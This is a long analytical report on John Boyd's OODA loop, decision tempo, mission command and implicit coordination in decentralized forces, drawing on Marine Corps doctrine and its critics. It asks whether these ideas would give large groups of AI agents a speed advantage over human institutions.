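# OODA loops, tempo and decision speed: does acting faster favour decentralized forces, and would it favour groups of AI agents?

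## The decision cycle, tempo and the question about AI

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how people and organizations make decisions while an opponent works against them. John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot, introduced the idea in briefings that he began giving in the second half of the 1970s, and the term has since spread from the armed forces to business and sport. In the popular version of the model, the side that gets through the loop faster wins. For this kind of speed, Boyd favoured forces whose junior leaders act on their own initiative. He also favoured maneuver warfare, a style of fighting that aims to break an opponent's ability to act together rather than to destroy its forces piece by piece.

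These ideas shaped the doctrine of the US Marine Corps. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), an edition of Boyd's briefings with commentary, describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff went further in 1996 and made completing the loop faster than any opponent a stated aim for American forces. Whether the lesson applies to large groups of AI agents depends a good deal on what "faster" means, and Boyd's own version of the loop is more complex than the popular one.

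### Boyd and his briefings

Boyd joined the US Air Force in 1951, flew briefly at the very end of the Korean War, and spent the next six years studying and teaching aerial tactics at the Fighter Weapons School in Nevada. According to Grant Hammond, his biographer and the editor of Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Boyd had a standing 40-dollar bet that he could let any pilot start on his tail and outmaneuver him for a kill within 40 seconds, and he never lost it. With the mathematician Tom Christie, Boyd then developed a method for comparing how well different fighters can maneuver at each speed and altitude. It showed every Soviet fighter ahead of its American counterpart, and Boyd applied that lesson in his work on the F-15 and F-16. Hammond admires Boyd without much reserve, so the anecdotes deserve some caution, but Osinga too treats Boyd's part in the design of those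 aircraft as beyond dispute.

After he retired as a colonel in 1975, Boyd read military history and science for two decades and turned what he read into briefing slides. He never wrote a book. A table in Slightly East of New (2010), from the website of his colleague Chet Richards, puts his main works after the Air Force at about 37,000 words, all in slides except for one essay of 3,900 words. He kept revising the slides, and Hammond has seen 19 versions of the main set.

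People disagree about what the OODA loop is partly because Boyd rarely used the phrase by itself. In Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), Richards went through the 319 slides Boyd made before his last briefing and found "OODA loop" standing alone on only five, never with a definition. Boyd nearly always wrote of operating *inside* an opponent's loop. Most people who use the term learned it from someone else's summary.

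### The four steps

Suppose two patrols approach the same bridge from opposite banks. A scout in patrol A sees movement behind a wall (observation). Her sergeant uses the map, his training and what happened at another bridge last week to work out whether the movement is villagers, a lost friendly patrol or the enemy (orientation). "Orientation" also refers to the resulting picture of the situation, which shapes how he interprets whatever he sees next. He chooses to send four soldiers round to the left while the others stay put (decision), and they go (action). Their move changes what both patrols can see, so the cycle starts again.

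Patrol B is going through the same steps. Suppose patrol A needs two minutes from first sighting to completed move, and patrol B needs five because its leader has to radio headquarters for permission. When permission comes, the approved move fits the positions that patrol A left three minutes earlier. Boyd based a theory of defeat on this kind of mismatch.

The *cycle time* is the time from observing a situation to having acted on it, here two minutes for one patrol and five for the other. Some of it is thinking, and some is what one might call *outside delay*, which faster thinking cannot shorten, such as the walk round to the left or patrol B's wait for headquarters to answer the radio.

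### The circle and Boyd's own diagram

Most people know the loop as four words joined by four arrows in a ring. Hammond and Osinga both write that Boyd never drew it that way. But outsiders did not simply make the ring up. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* reports that Richards drew the loop as four words in a cycle for a 1989 briefing at the aircraft maker Lockheed, and credited Boyd. Boyd had not yet drawn the loop himself.

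Boyd produced a drawing of the loop in 1995. Richards recalls a pencil draft that arrived by post with a request to turn it into a computer graphic, followed by months of argument over which way the arrows inside the orientation box should point. Boyd eventually connected everything in the box to everything else. The scan in Marine Corps University's *The Essence of Winning and Losing* shows that he called the result a sketch and put the word "loop" in quotation marks. The press cut off part of the drawing in the 2018 edition of the briefings, and Air University's *Errata* supplies the missing part.

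Read from left to right, the sketch shows the familiar sequence. Observation takes in outside information and unfolding circumstances and feeds into orientation, then decision, then action. The sketch also includes three things that the ring leaves out.

- Orientation has an inside. Boyd put five elements there: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and the work of taking ideas apart and recombining them. Two people who observe the same movement behind the same wall may therefore orient differently.
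- Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation back to observation and forward to action. The forward arrow goes around the decision step altogether. A trained soldier who comes under fire drops to the ground without choosing to.
- Feedback runs to observation from decision as well as from action. Boyd labelled decision "hypothesis" and action "test", so a side may act partly in order to find out what is going on.

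In Armed Forces Journal's *Looped back in* (2011), Air Force officer Dave Lyle went through the sketch and concluded that no step has to finish before another begins. Patrol A's scout keeps watching while the sergeant thinks, and the sergeant's suspicions affect where the scout looks. Boyd had made the main point years earlier on a slide in a briefing that Slightly East of New (2026) reproduces: orientation "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act".

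If the OODA loop is drawn as a ring, a side can improve only by going round it faster. Boyd's sketch also allows a side to improve by understanding the situation better, or by training until fewer situations call for a deliberate decision. Lyle complained that the American defence establishment bought equipment and wrote doctrine to suit the ring version. He granted that quick decision loops matter in tactical situations, but thought that strategy often requires a side to slow down and watch.

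### Three things called speed

When people say that one side is "faster", they may mean that it takes less time over each decision, makes more decisions per hour, or moves more quickly across the ground. A side can easily be faster in one of these senses without being faster in the others.

A headquarters that needs six hours to turn a report into an order can issue an order every two hours if it has three planning teams with staggered starts. A side that has *n* cycles under way at once, each lasting a time *T*, completes *n*/*T* of them per unit of time. Adding teams raises this rate but doesn't shorten each cycle, so the headquarters still can't respond to a surprise at noon until six. *Tempo* is the rate at which a side completes decisions and actions, measured against its opponent's rate. A side can therefore gain tempo by speeding up or by slowing its opponent down, and Boyd recommends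 in his slides doing both together. Hammond adds that Boyd wanted commanders to vary their tempo and to know when to slow down.

The distinction also weakens a well-known objection. Brown and Osinga report Major J. P. Storr's view that real armies have no OODA loops, because they have many decisions in progress at once at different levels. This is a fair criticism of the ring, but it shows only that an army has many cycle times and that a single figure for "its" loop will mislead, not that cycle time is meaningless.

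Speed of movement is another separate matter. A tank column that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour gains little from that speed while it waits for orders. Boyd started from the idea of a fighter that could gain *and lose* energy faster than its opponent while turning inside it, so he was concerned with how quickly a pilot could change what he was doing. Fighter designers had usually focused on top speed, which he thought was a mistake.

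In *Speed versus Quickness*, Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, describes a side that reacts very fast to a false picture and so rushes in the wrong direction. His historical example is Normandy in 1944. The Allies persuaded the German command that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais, and they could check from decoded German messages that the deception was working. Spinney thinks German units on the ground had the faster tactical loops but lost the initiative anyway. He concludes that in such a case the deceiver is the "quicker" side, even if it acts more slowly.

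The history is a useful warning, but if we redefine the quicker side as whichever side controls events, then "the quicker side wins" is close to true by definition, and no campaign or experiment could count against it. To test the claim, we have to measure cycle time and tempo by the clock, without looking at who won, and treat the quality of orientation as a separate cause.

### Who is allowed to decide

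Patrol B lost its three minutes because a rule required it to ask permission. A *decentralized force* lets its lower-level leaders decide without asking. This has little to do with how spread out the units are, so a scattered force that must radio headquarters for permission before every move is centralized.

*Mission command* is the usual way of running such a force. A superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them choose how. Boyd took the idea from the German army, and a slide that Brown and Osinga reprint describes it as a contract. The subordinate agrees to make his actions serve the superior's intent, and in return gets wide freedom over the means. Before agreeing, he may object that the task is not feasible or that he lacks the resources for it. Once he agrees, the superior is entitled to expect the result. In 2012 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint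 Chiefs, issued a paper endorsing mission command. Hammond welcomed it, saying the military had at last taken Boyd's advice, and remarked that the work of living up to it in exercises and routine operations would never end.

The same slide also states a limitation of the contract, which binds one superior to one subordinate but gives no method for coordinating many subordinates. Twenty patrols that each choose sensibly may still get in one another's way. Boyd's answer relied on units sharing an aim and a picture of the situation, so that they could coordinate with few messages.

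### The question about AI collectives

An AI agent here means a program that pursues a task over many steps, choosing its own actions (running code, searching, sending messages) without a person directing each one. An *AI collective* is many such agents exchanging information and working toward a common goal. It looks like an extreme form of decentralized force. Each agent may decide in seconds or minutes, while a ministry or a company board takes weeks, and the operator can add agents by paying for more computing.

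Suppose a thousand agents each take ten minutes to complete a cycle. Together they complete a hundred cycles a minute, but each agent still needs at least ten minutes to respond to news. Adding agents therefore increases only the rate at which the group acts. Each action may also change something that other agents are relying on. One agent might rewrite a file while another is still working from the old version, or two might promise the same money to different suppliers. To prevent this, the agents have to send messages, wait for each other, check, and sometimes redo work. *Coordination overhead* is the time and effort that a group spends on keeping its members consistent instead of on the task.

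The need to coordinate could amplify or erode the speed advantage of a large AI collective over human institutions. Erosion is the more obvious guess, since overhead tends to grow with the size of the group, but human institutions also lose a lot of time to meetings, approvals and unread memos. If agents can coordinate in seconds where people need days, the gap could be wider for large joint projects than for single decisions. Outside delays would narrow it, because agents must wait as long as people do for a laboratory culture to grow or a court date to arrive.

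Boyd's setting was also a contest between two sides that each wanted to beat the other. A human institution may be in such a contest with an AI collective, as a rival or a target, or it may instead be the collective's supervisor. For a supervisor, the relevant measure is whether people can notice an action and stop it before it becomes irreversible.

### What could count as evidence

Boyd's work does little to settle this. Osinga, who defends Boyd against most of his critics, concedes that Boyd picked historical cases to fit patterns he had first noticed in air combat and never tested the loop as a hypothesis. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and none of it directly addresses the whole question.

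This report first explains why acting faster should defeat an opponent and how a decentralized force can gain initiative without losing the benefit to poor coordination. It then uses mathematical models to make those arguments exact, including the argument about how much of their speed advantage AI agents would keep when they have to coordinate. The models show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether a real army or group of agents meets them.

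Historical campaigns have real stakes and real opponents, but the faster side was often also better trained or better supplied, or achieved surprise, and nobody can rerun the campaign without one of those advantages. Experiments with pilots, game players and command staffs can vary speed deliberately, but they use small groups and artificial tasks. Military AI already in service provides evidence only about how much time human approval adds once a machine has done the rest of the work.

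The report turns last to evidence about AI agents, which comes from experiments and field cases. Experiments can compare a group of agents with a single agent on the same task and measure the overhead, but they usually include no opponent trying to disrupt the agents. Field cases involve both opponents and institutions that had to respond, but they are few and recent, and much of the information about them comes from the companies involved.

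## Why acting faster is supposed to defeat an opponent

Boyd thought that a force usually breaks down because its members' picture of the situation no longer fits the situation, and that rapid, irregular action by the other side is a good way to cause this. This advantage of speed is separate from getting more done in a day. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, similarly explains operating inside an opponent's loop as repeatedly changing the situation faster than the opponent can figure it out.

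### From speed to collapse

Boyd used the term "fast transients" for a fighter aircraft's abrupt switches from one maneuver to another. In "Patterns of Conflict", his longest briefing, he extended the idea from aircraft to armies. He scattered the argument over more than a hundred slides. Arranged in order, with A as the faster side and B as the slower, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A acts more quickly than B, and also less conspicuously and less regularly. While A shortens its own cycle it tries to lengthen B's, for instance by hiding its movements or interfering with B's communications.
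2. B's picture of the situation goes out of date. Or B ends up with several pictures that fit the reports equally well, which Boyd called ambiguity. (In deception, by contrast, B has one clear picture and it is wrong.)
3. B acts on its picture, so its responses don't fit. It overreacts to some threats and underreacts to others.
4. Before B has repaired one error, A has created the next problem. Boyd called the result overload, meaning more threatening events than B can cope with, mentally or physically.
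5. B's units stop acting together. Each deals with its own emergency, and people begin to mistrust the reports and orders they receive. B then collapses, possibly with most of its soldiers and weapons intact.

Boyd saw this as a correction to Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who used *friction* to mean everything that makes action in war harder than it looks on paper. Boyd thought Clausewitz wanted a commander to overcome his own friction but never considered how to increase the enemy's.

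Simple arithmetic can show that a slow side acts on old information, but whether this makes an army fall apart depends on how people behave under pressure. Even people who like Boyd's theory say that collapse takes more than speed. Richards says B panics when the situation is both ambiguous and threatening, so a staff that is confused but in no danger may not panic. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, an article from Marine Corps University, adds that planners need to understand the nodes and connections that hold the opponent together before they can set off a cascading collapse.

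### How old a picture gets

Suppose A is attacking a small town and completes a decision cycle every ten minutes. B is defending the town, takes thirty minutes per cycle, and has one reserve unit to send wherever it expects the attack.

| Minute | Attacker A | Defender B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is on the north road | Sees A on the north road |
| 10 | Has moved to the eastern ford | Works out what the report means |
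| 20 | Has crossed and reached the supply road to the south | Sends the reserve to the north road |
| 30 | Has blocked the supply road | Reserve arrives in the north; B sees the roadblock |
| 40 | Has left a few guards and moved off | Works out what the roadblock means |
| 50 | Is close to the western bridge | Sends the reserve to the supply road |
| 60 | Holds the western bridge | Reserve arrives at the supply road |

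Each of B's decisions would have made sense half an hour earlier. William Lind, a civilian ally of Boyd's, likewise writes in his *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* that by the time the slower side acts, the faster side is doing something else.

When an action takes effect, the information behind it is as old as the cycle that produced it. B acts on information that is 30 minutes old, and A makes three moves in that time. A acts on information that is 10 minutes old, and B completes a move in only one of every three such intervals. Measured in enemy moves, the age of a side's information is its own cycle time divided by its opponent's, which is 3 for B and 1/3 for A. If A cuts its cycle to five minutes, B's information will be six moves old, even though B's own cycle has not changed. This is why Boyd and the Marine Corps both care about relative speed.

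The example also fits the Marine Corps' definition of surprise. In its manuals, an enemy is surprised if he notices something too late to react effectively, so B was surprised despite seeing the roadblock clearly.

### The doctrinal version

The argument entered official doctrine with the U.S. Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* (FMFM 1, 1989). The manual contrasts maneuver with attrition, in which a force wins by destroying enough men and materiel. It treats tempo as a weapon, often the most important one, for a force that fights by maneuver. Its 1997 successor, MCDP 1, broadened "maneuver" to include maneuver in time, by operating faster, as well as in space.

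Both manuals credit Boyd in a footnote. Tom Kratman, a novelist, former infantry officer and critic of the theory, reproduces it in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*. According to the footnote, the side that consistently completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows with each cycle, and its enemy's reactions become slower and slower by comparison until events overtake him. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 manual MCDP 6, repeats the claim in its main text: the faster side gains "an ever-increasing advantage with each cycle".

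The town example doesn't support this. B's reserve is three moves late at both minute 30 and minute 60, and if the cycle times stay fixed, B stays equally far behind for as long as the fight lasts. A's lead in completed moves grows from two after half an hour to four after an hour, but that lead isn't an advantage until something makes the errors accumulate.

One possibility is that B builds up a backlog. Suppose each of A's moves creates a problem for B, and B can solve one problem per cycle. B then has two unsolved problems after half an hour, four after an hour and twelve after three hours, so its position steadily worsens. But if B had three staff teams and three reserve units, it could solve three problems per cycle. It would still be half an hour late in dealing with each one, but the backlog would never grow. Whether A's advantage increases therefore depends on B's tempo, meaning how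 many problems it can handle per hour, while B's cycle time affects only how late it responds.

Errors can also carry over from one cycle to the next. B's reserve starts its second move from the north road, where the first mistake left it, so it has further to go.

A third possibility is that B slows down. *Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps tactics manual MCDP 1-3, illustrates this with a basketball team that concedes a basket on a fast break, loses the ball as it comes back into play and concedes again. Passes go astray, the players argue, and they more or less give up. If confusion stretches B's cycle from 30 minutes to 40 and then 50, A makes three moves during each of B's cycles, then four, then five. A's advantage grows, as the manuals say it will, but it grows because B loses composure. The analogy provides no evidence on how often that happens to armies, and basketball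 teams can also call time-outs and recover.

An army may get time to recover when its enemy slows down. *Warfighting* warns that no force can keep up a high tempo indefinitely, and predicts a pattern of "fast, slow, fast again". During A's slow phase, B can clear its backlog and move its reserve back to a sensible position. A therefore has to break B before A needs to rest, or at least do damage that B can't repair while A rests.

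MCDP 6 goes further and claims that even a small difference in speed can quickly be decisive if the faster side exploits it repeatedly. But repetition alone isn't enough. Suppose side A takes ten minutes per move and side B takes eleven. A needs 110 minutes to get one move ahead (eleven moves to ten), and until then both sides act on information of nearly the same age. Small differences do matter when one late response has serious consequences, as when both sides race for the same bridge.

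### When the claim follows

A's moves have to change what B needs to know. If A moves every ten minutes but always to attack the same hill from the same side, B can keep its guns pointed at that slope and ignore the details. Boyd criticized Napoleon's later battles for this kind of predictability, because the approach marches were deceptive but the assaults were standardized. This is why Boyd nearly always paired quickness with irregularity.

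For speed to defeat B, B must also need to respond. A garrison with thick walls and six months of food can ignore the besiegers' movements, and so can a defender whose preparations work against everything the attacker might try. *The Weakness of OODA* (Cavanaugh, 2021), by an American Army officer, makes the point by imagining the fastest and smartest mosquito in the world, which could outfly anyone but is too small to do much harm. The mathematics of cycle times leaves out how much each move can do.

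Finally, A's choices have to stay good enough at speed. Suppose a headquarters that takes 20 minutes over a decision makes three moves an hour, and five out of six do some good. That gives 2.5 useful moves an hour. If it takes ten minutes instead, it makes six moves an hour, but perhaps only one in three does any good. It is then worse off despite doubling its tempo, with two useful moves an hour and four that waste effort or lose lives. A's own units may also get in each other's way as the pace rises, which this arithmetic leaves out. The Marine Corps concedes in *Warfighting* that maneuver done badly carries a greater risk of catastrophic failure than attrition does.

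So the doctrinal claim holds when a dangerous attacker varies its actions and still judges well at speed, and the defender has to respond but can't correct its errors in time. Many fights may meet these fairly specific conditions, but the manuals apply the claim to any two-sided conflict.

### Storr and the missing loop

Jim Storr, the British officer who denies that real armies have OODA loops, supports his view with a calculation quoted in Richards (2020), *Boyd's OODA Loop*. A division takes about 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out. If it finished each step before starting the next, it would go about 36 hours without looking at the enemy. In a competent division, scouts keep reporting while the staff plans and the battalions move.

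This objection undermines the table above. B's lookouts would see A leave the north road at minute 10. If the reserve has a working radio and B's commander is willing to change his mind, he can cancel the march to the north before the reserve sets off. How old B's information is when it acts then depends on how late it can still change the action. If B can redirect its reserve in five minutes, it acts on information that is five minutes old, however long its formal planning takes.

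Richards concedes that the simple loop is a poor model, but replies that Boyd didn't mean it that way. Cycle time still makes sense as the delay between a new observation and a changed action, but we can't calculate it by adding up the phases in a planning manual. It will also differ between a platoon that spots a sniper and a corps that needs to move its supply dumps.

On this answer, "getting inside the enemy's loop" is an incomplete description, because it doesn't specify which level of the enemy's force is meant. An attacker may move too fast for the battalion in front of him and still be far too slow to outpace the division behind it, which has spent all day moving a brigade into his path. *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, Ed Beakley's reply to Storr, goes back to the air war over Korea, where Boyd was trying to explain why American pilots did so much better than their opponents.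 The idea of a single loop makes the most sense in a dogfight, since one person does the observing, orienting, deciding and acting, but we can learn little from that about a division, where many people share the work.

### Timing and the value of waiting

Alastair Luft, a Canadian officer, thinks the emphasis on speed has led people to neglect timing. In The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, he borrows the idea of the half-beat from the martial artist Bruce Lee. When a boxer throws a jab and then a cross, the punches are the beats, and the half-beat is the moment after the jab lands and before the cross starts. A good opponent hits him then, when he is easiest to catch off balance. Luft advises looking for the equivalent moment in an enemy's operations rather than going through one's own loop as fast as possible.

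Lee described two ways to create the opening. A fighter can move slowly until his opponent has adjusted to the pace, then suddenly speed up. Or he can move at a normal or fast pace and then delay the final blow, so that the opponent commits to a defence too early. The second method fits especially poorly with the popular version of Boyd's theory, because the fighter gains by acting later than his opponent expects.

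Boyd recommended something similar in the last part of "Patterns of Conflict", where he designed a defence against blitzkrieg, the German style of attack with fast armoured columns. The defender arranges his forces so that the attacker forms a false picture of them. He thins out some sectors and lets the attacker push into them, using delaying actions and pretended retreats, until the columns are strung out. He holds back his armoured reserve until the attacker is overextended. Boyd warned against too many small counterattacks along the way, because they use up the forces needed for the large one and are difficult to break off, so the defender passes up many opportunities to act.

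The Marine Corps makes a comparable exception in *Warfighting*, which prefers boldness to timidity except against an enemy patient enough to wait until his opponent has committed himself irrevocably. MCDP 6 adds that the ability to act quickly doesn't rule out waiting for the right moment.

Luft's boxer still has to be fast. If an opening lasts five minutes and a side needs ten to notice it and act, it will miss the opening unless somebody predicted it and prepared the move. Waiting therefore works best for a force that *could* act at once. A short cycle time is valuable to such a force even while it does nothing, whereas a high rate of action may be a waste. When the manuals recommend "speed", they tend not to distinguish cycle time from rate of action.

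Luft's historical examples are less convincing than the boxing example. He cites the September 2019 drone attack that briefly stopped half of Saudi Aramco's production, just before the company sold shares to the public, and suggests that the timing may have mattered more than the physical damage. He may be right, but an attack on that scale would have alarmed investors and the Saudi government at any time, and we don't know how they would have reacted to the same attack a year earlier.

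### Acting fast on a wrong picture

Acting quickly also leads to more mistakes when reports are unreliable. Suppose the enemy is in one of two places, and each report has a 70 per cent chance of naming the right one, independently of the others. A commander who waits for three reports and goes with the majority will be right about 78 per cent of the time. A commander who sends troops wherever each new report points has about a 66 per cent chance of sending them to the wrong place at least once. If the enemy stays put, the slower commander does better.

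If the enemy moves between reports, the slower commander loses the benefit of having three, because each describes a different situation. He has to choose between one fresh report that may be wrong and older ones that no longer apply. I think the most defensible form of Boyd's claim about ambiguity is that a fast opponent makes the slower commander's information out of date and also takes away the time he would need to sort the good reports from the bad.

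But a short cycle can also help a side that acts on a false report find out sooner and correct itself. This works only if the action is reversible and its results reveal the mistake. Two retired Army colonels, Kevin Benson and Steven Rotkoff, argued in *Goodbye, OODA Loop* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that results often don't reveal the mistake. They distinguish complicated problems from complex ones. Crossing a minefield under fire is complicated. It is very hard, but physics governs it, and a staff can work out how much smoke and artillery the crossing needs. Stabilizing a foreign country is complex, because anyone who lives there may react in ways that nobody expected.

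Their main example is the insurgency in Iraq. In late 2003 American leaders saw large numbers of unemployed Sunni men and knew that the insurgents recruited from the same group. They concluded that unemployment was driving the violence, and spent heavily on public works that did little for either the infrastructure or the security situation. Benson and Rotkoff think the theory survived because it was plausible and people had become attached to it. In their view the violence fell only when the Sons of Iraq, local groups allied with the Americans, gave these men dignity as well as jobs. (Since the groups did provide jobs, the unemployment theory may have been incomplete rather than wrong.)

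The colonels propose replacing the OODA loop with acting first, observing what happens and acting again. They also want "red teams", small groups who stay out of the planning and are free to question it. In one exercise, a red team imagines that the plan has failed disastrously and works out why. This is partly meant to slow the staff down.

Boyd's defenders replied quickly. Lyle complained that everyone was using the wrong picture of the loop, and Zenpundit, a strategy blog, objected that the loop isn't linear and doesn't force anyone to narrow what they look at. Greenwood and Hoffman, in the Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, think the criticism of the loop would be fair if the abbreviated version were the only one, but that it overlooks Boyd's richer version. Even so, they propose a different model for strategists, whose stages are discovery, design, decision,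 and dissemination and monitoring.

The defenders are right about the diagram, since "act, observe, act again" is also a loop and Boyd had labelled action a test. But the Iraq example is a problem for any theory that recommends speed, whatever its diagram, because going round the loop twice as fast would have produced twice as many public works. Spinney calls this condition "incestuous amplification", in which people's orientation distorts what they observe, and the distorted observations then confirm the orientation. He notes that a side can do this to itself without an enemy's help. If that is the danger, a red team may be worth the loss of tempo, and Boyd's stress on orientation supports the colonels more than they acknowledge.

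### Winning quickly and losing the war

Cavanaugh mainly objects that tactical speed doesn't add up to strategic success. The ground war against Iraq in 1991 took 100 hours, and the coalition was far faster than the Iraqi army throughout. But he writes that few people would call the Western record in Iraq over the following three decades a success. Being faster than one opponent may also not help against another, and a run of quick victories can frighten other countries into joining forces against the winner, as Napoleon's did.

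He also argues that if speed decided conflicts, North Korea would get whatever it wanted, since a dictator can order an attack without persuading anyone. This example is weaker because the freedom to strike first is a single head start, while Boyd's theory concerns a side that keeps adapting faster than its opponent once fighting has begun. A dictatorship may be very bad at adapting if nobody dares to report bad news.

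In his slides on grand strategy, Boyd said a country should end its conflicts on favourable terms without causing new ones, and should attract countries that haven't taken sides. He noticed that these aims seemed to clash with tactics designed to spread panic and confusion. He argued that a quick victory keeps casualties and destruction low, while the sudden collapse makes the defeated government look corrupt and incompetent. Generous terms could then lead to a lasting peace.

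The 2003 invasion of Iraq quickly brought down the government, but a long insurgency followed. Boyd might have replied that the coalition didn't offer generous terms, since it dismissed members of the ruling party and disbanded the army. But then success depends largely on generous terms, and the argument about cycle times neither gives a government a reason to offer them nor explains how acting faster would lead it to do so. Boyd's grand strategy is sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from his theory of tempo.

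### What remains to test

Most of these replies make the same point, that Boyd cared more about good orientation and relative timing than about raw speed. *Boyd's Real OODA Loop* (Richards, 2018) quotes a summary in which the common mechanism is to distort the enemy's perception of time. A can do this by changing the situation more often, or by making each change harder to understand. The relevant comparison is then between how often A changes the situation and how long B takes to understand each change. Deception can lengthen that time even if A is slow.

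Osinga puts more weight on learning. INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010), a summary that relies on his book *Science, Strategy and War*, gives the main idea as that the systems around us keep changing, so our ways of understanding them have to keep changing too. Chicago Boyz's *A History of the OODA Loop* also treats the loop as a theory of learning, and credits Osinga with tracing its origins to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner and Jean Piaget.

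These readings of Boyd are well supported, but they again risk making a theory that no battle could disprove, unless people measure orientation and timing before they know who won. An experimenter can measure orientation by stopping a game at intervals, asking each commander where the enemy is and what the enemy will do next, and comparing the answers with the truth. To test timing, an analyst has to name the vulnerable moment in advance.

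With such measures, the theory can be tested. If A shortens its cycle and B changes nothing, more of B's actions should come too late to fit the situation. The effect should be larger when A varies its moves than when it follows a routine, and should mostly disappear when B has no need to respond. Speed should also help a side with an accurate picture of the situation more than a side with a false one. If it helps both equally, the popular model of the loop as a simple ring is better than Boyd's defenders allow. If the faster of two sides with equally accurate pictures does no better, orientation explains the results and the theory doesn't need tempo.

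The final collapse should also leave traces. Boyd listed widespread confusion, frequent envelopments and large numbers of prisoners as signs that maneuver is working. A force that collapses in the way he described should lose its ability to act together while it still has plenty of soldiers and ammunition. If a force keeps giving sensible orders until it runs out of soldiers, it has lost by attrition, however fast its opponent moved. Prisoner counts alone can't distinguish the two, because hungry or surrounded troops also surrender to slow armies. The order of events is better evidence, particularly whether the losing force's responses stopped fitting the situation before its losses became severe.

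## How a decentralized force coordinates without slowing down

Quick, irregular action is meant to break up the enemy, but it can also break up the side that tries it. A company that changes direction three times in an afternoon may confuse its own artillery as much as its opponent. Boyd took up this problem in a short briefing called "Organic Design for Command and Control". Variety and rapidity, Boyd writes there, tend to increase friction, while harmony and initiative tend to reduce it. A force that has only variety and rapidity ends in disorder and eventually chaos. With only harmony and initiative, it becomes rigid, predictable and unable to adapt. (Initiative may look out of place beside harmony. Boyd pairs them because he thinks people act vigorously on their own only when the group has a direction.)

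Boyd was reacting to a run of American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and the abandoned attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980 (Desert I). The armed forces had responded by asking for more sensors, computers and satellites, all tied into one system. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Marine Corps manual *Command and Control* (MCDP 6, 1996), the historian Martin van Creveld writes that an organization that lacks the information for a task can either process more information or redesign itself and the task so that it needs less. Boyd wanted the armed forces to redesign themselves and their tasks in this way.

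### Coordinating with few messages

*Explicit coordination* means acting together through messages, meetings, plans and approvals. *Implicit coordination* relies on members' shared understanding of the situation and shared aim, so it needs few messages. Two soldiers who have cleared fifty houses together don't discuss who goes left. Each predicts what the other will do and acts to fit, so implicit coordination depends on how accurate their predictions are.

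Boyd's method for getting good predictions is to put people with different skills through many different situations together. Each person watches both the situation and the others. After enough repetition, they form similar mental images of what is going on and come to trust one another. They can then leave much unsaid, which saves time and gives the enemy less to intercept.

He warns against the opposite arrangement, in which a headquarters builds up internal procedures until its people attend mainly to one another. To support this, he combines Gödel's proof, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics into the claim that nobody can determine the character of a system from inside it. Those results concern formal mathematics, particles and heat, and they prove nothing about headquarters. The Marine Corps argues more plainly that a large staff with many compartments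 needs more information to function, needs more people to handle that information, and gets slower as it grows. A platoon leader who spends 15 minutes of every hour reporting upwards also has a quarter less time to watch the enemy.

Boyd overstated how much can go unsaid. He claimed that the secret of the German command system lay in what officers did not tell each other. But General William DePuy, who had fought the Germans and led the US Army's new doctrine command in the 1970s, was most impressed by how constantly they communicated in combat and how actively their leaders led, according to War on the Rocks. Boyd's own list of reasons for blitzkrieg's success includes superior mobile communications. One of his model commanders, the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, had a signals staff listening to his divisions' radio networks around the clock in June 1967. Gavish also listened in himself,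 which once let him correct an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters.

These accounts are consistent if we distinguish messages that inform people from messages that people have to wait for. Gavish's listening did not delay his subordinates, because nobody had to stop and answer him. Boyd asked for this kind of supervision when he wrote that assessment should be invisible and not interfere with operations. Implicit coordination probably saves time more by removing waits than by reducing communication.

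### Loops that turn at different speeds

In "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd asks how fast-moving columns can keep up their pace and change direction abruptly without the whole effort falling apart. He starts from the fact that different levels of an army have different cycle times, which the Marine Corps also recognizes. The cycles are longer at higher levels, he adds, because commanders there have more events to consider.

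Suppose a platoon completes a cycle in 20 minutes and its battalion takes two hours, so the platoon completes six cycles for each of the battalion's. If the battalion must approve each move, the platoon slows to the battalion's pace. If the platoon acts on its own, after two hours it may be doing something that no longer helps anyone else.

Boyd's solution is to let the fast cycles run inside the slow one. The higher commander sets a broad pattern, and lower leaders do as they like within it. For this to work, the battalion commander's orders to the platoon have to stay valid through six changes of situation. An order to cross at the northern ford may be out of date after one change, but an order to stop the enemy from using the road may last all day. The Marine Corps therefore splits a mission into a task and an *intent*, the reason for the task, and tells subordinates that the intent matters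 more than the task. When events make the task pointless, they should find another way to achieve the intent.

The mission contract is based on the same split, but it binds only two people. A battalion of nine platoons has 36 pairs that might collide, and no lieutenant can negotiate with eight neighbours every 20 minutes.

### The main effort

Boyd's device for coordinating the whole group is the *main effort* (in German, *Schwerpunkt*), the declared focus of an operation, which separate units use to align their own decisions. Suppose a battalion commander names A Company's attack on a river crossing as the main effort, with B and C Companies in support. C Company then finds an unguarded road leading away from the river. Under the contract alone, its captain could reasonably argue for advancing down the road. Because he knows the main effort, he looks for a way to help A Company and uses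 the road to get behind the guns firing on the crossing. When A and B Companies both call for the same artillery battery, its commander serves A Company first without asking anyone.

So one short announcement settles in advance many disputes about priority that would otherwise go up to headquarters. It also allows the battalion to be weak elsewhere, which Boyd considered necessary because strength at one point has to come from others. But the announcement leaves plenty undecided. B Company may go after the same guns as C Company, and the two may run into each other on the way.

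The device also depends on the higher commander choosing the right direction for it. In 1918 small German assault teams slipped through gaps in the Allied line and did very well at battalion level and below, but the offensives failed at army level. Boyd partly blames Ludendorff, who directed them, for repeatedly sending reserves to places where the defence had hardened. Communications were also too immobile for commanders to find out quickly which teams had got through, which limited what the junior leaders' initiative could achieve.

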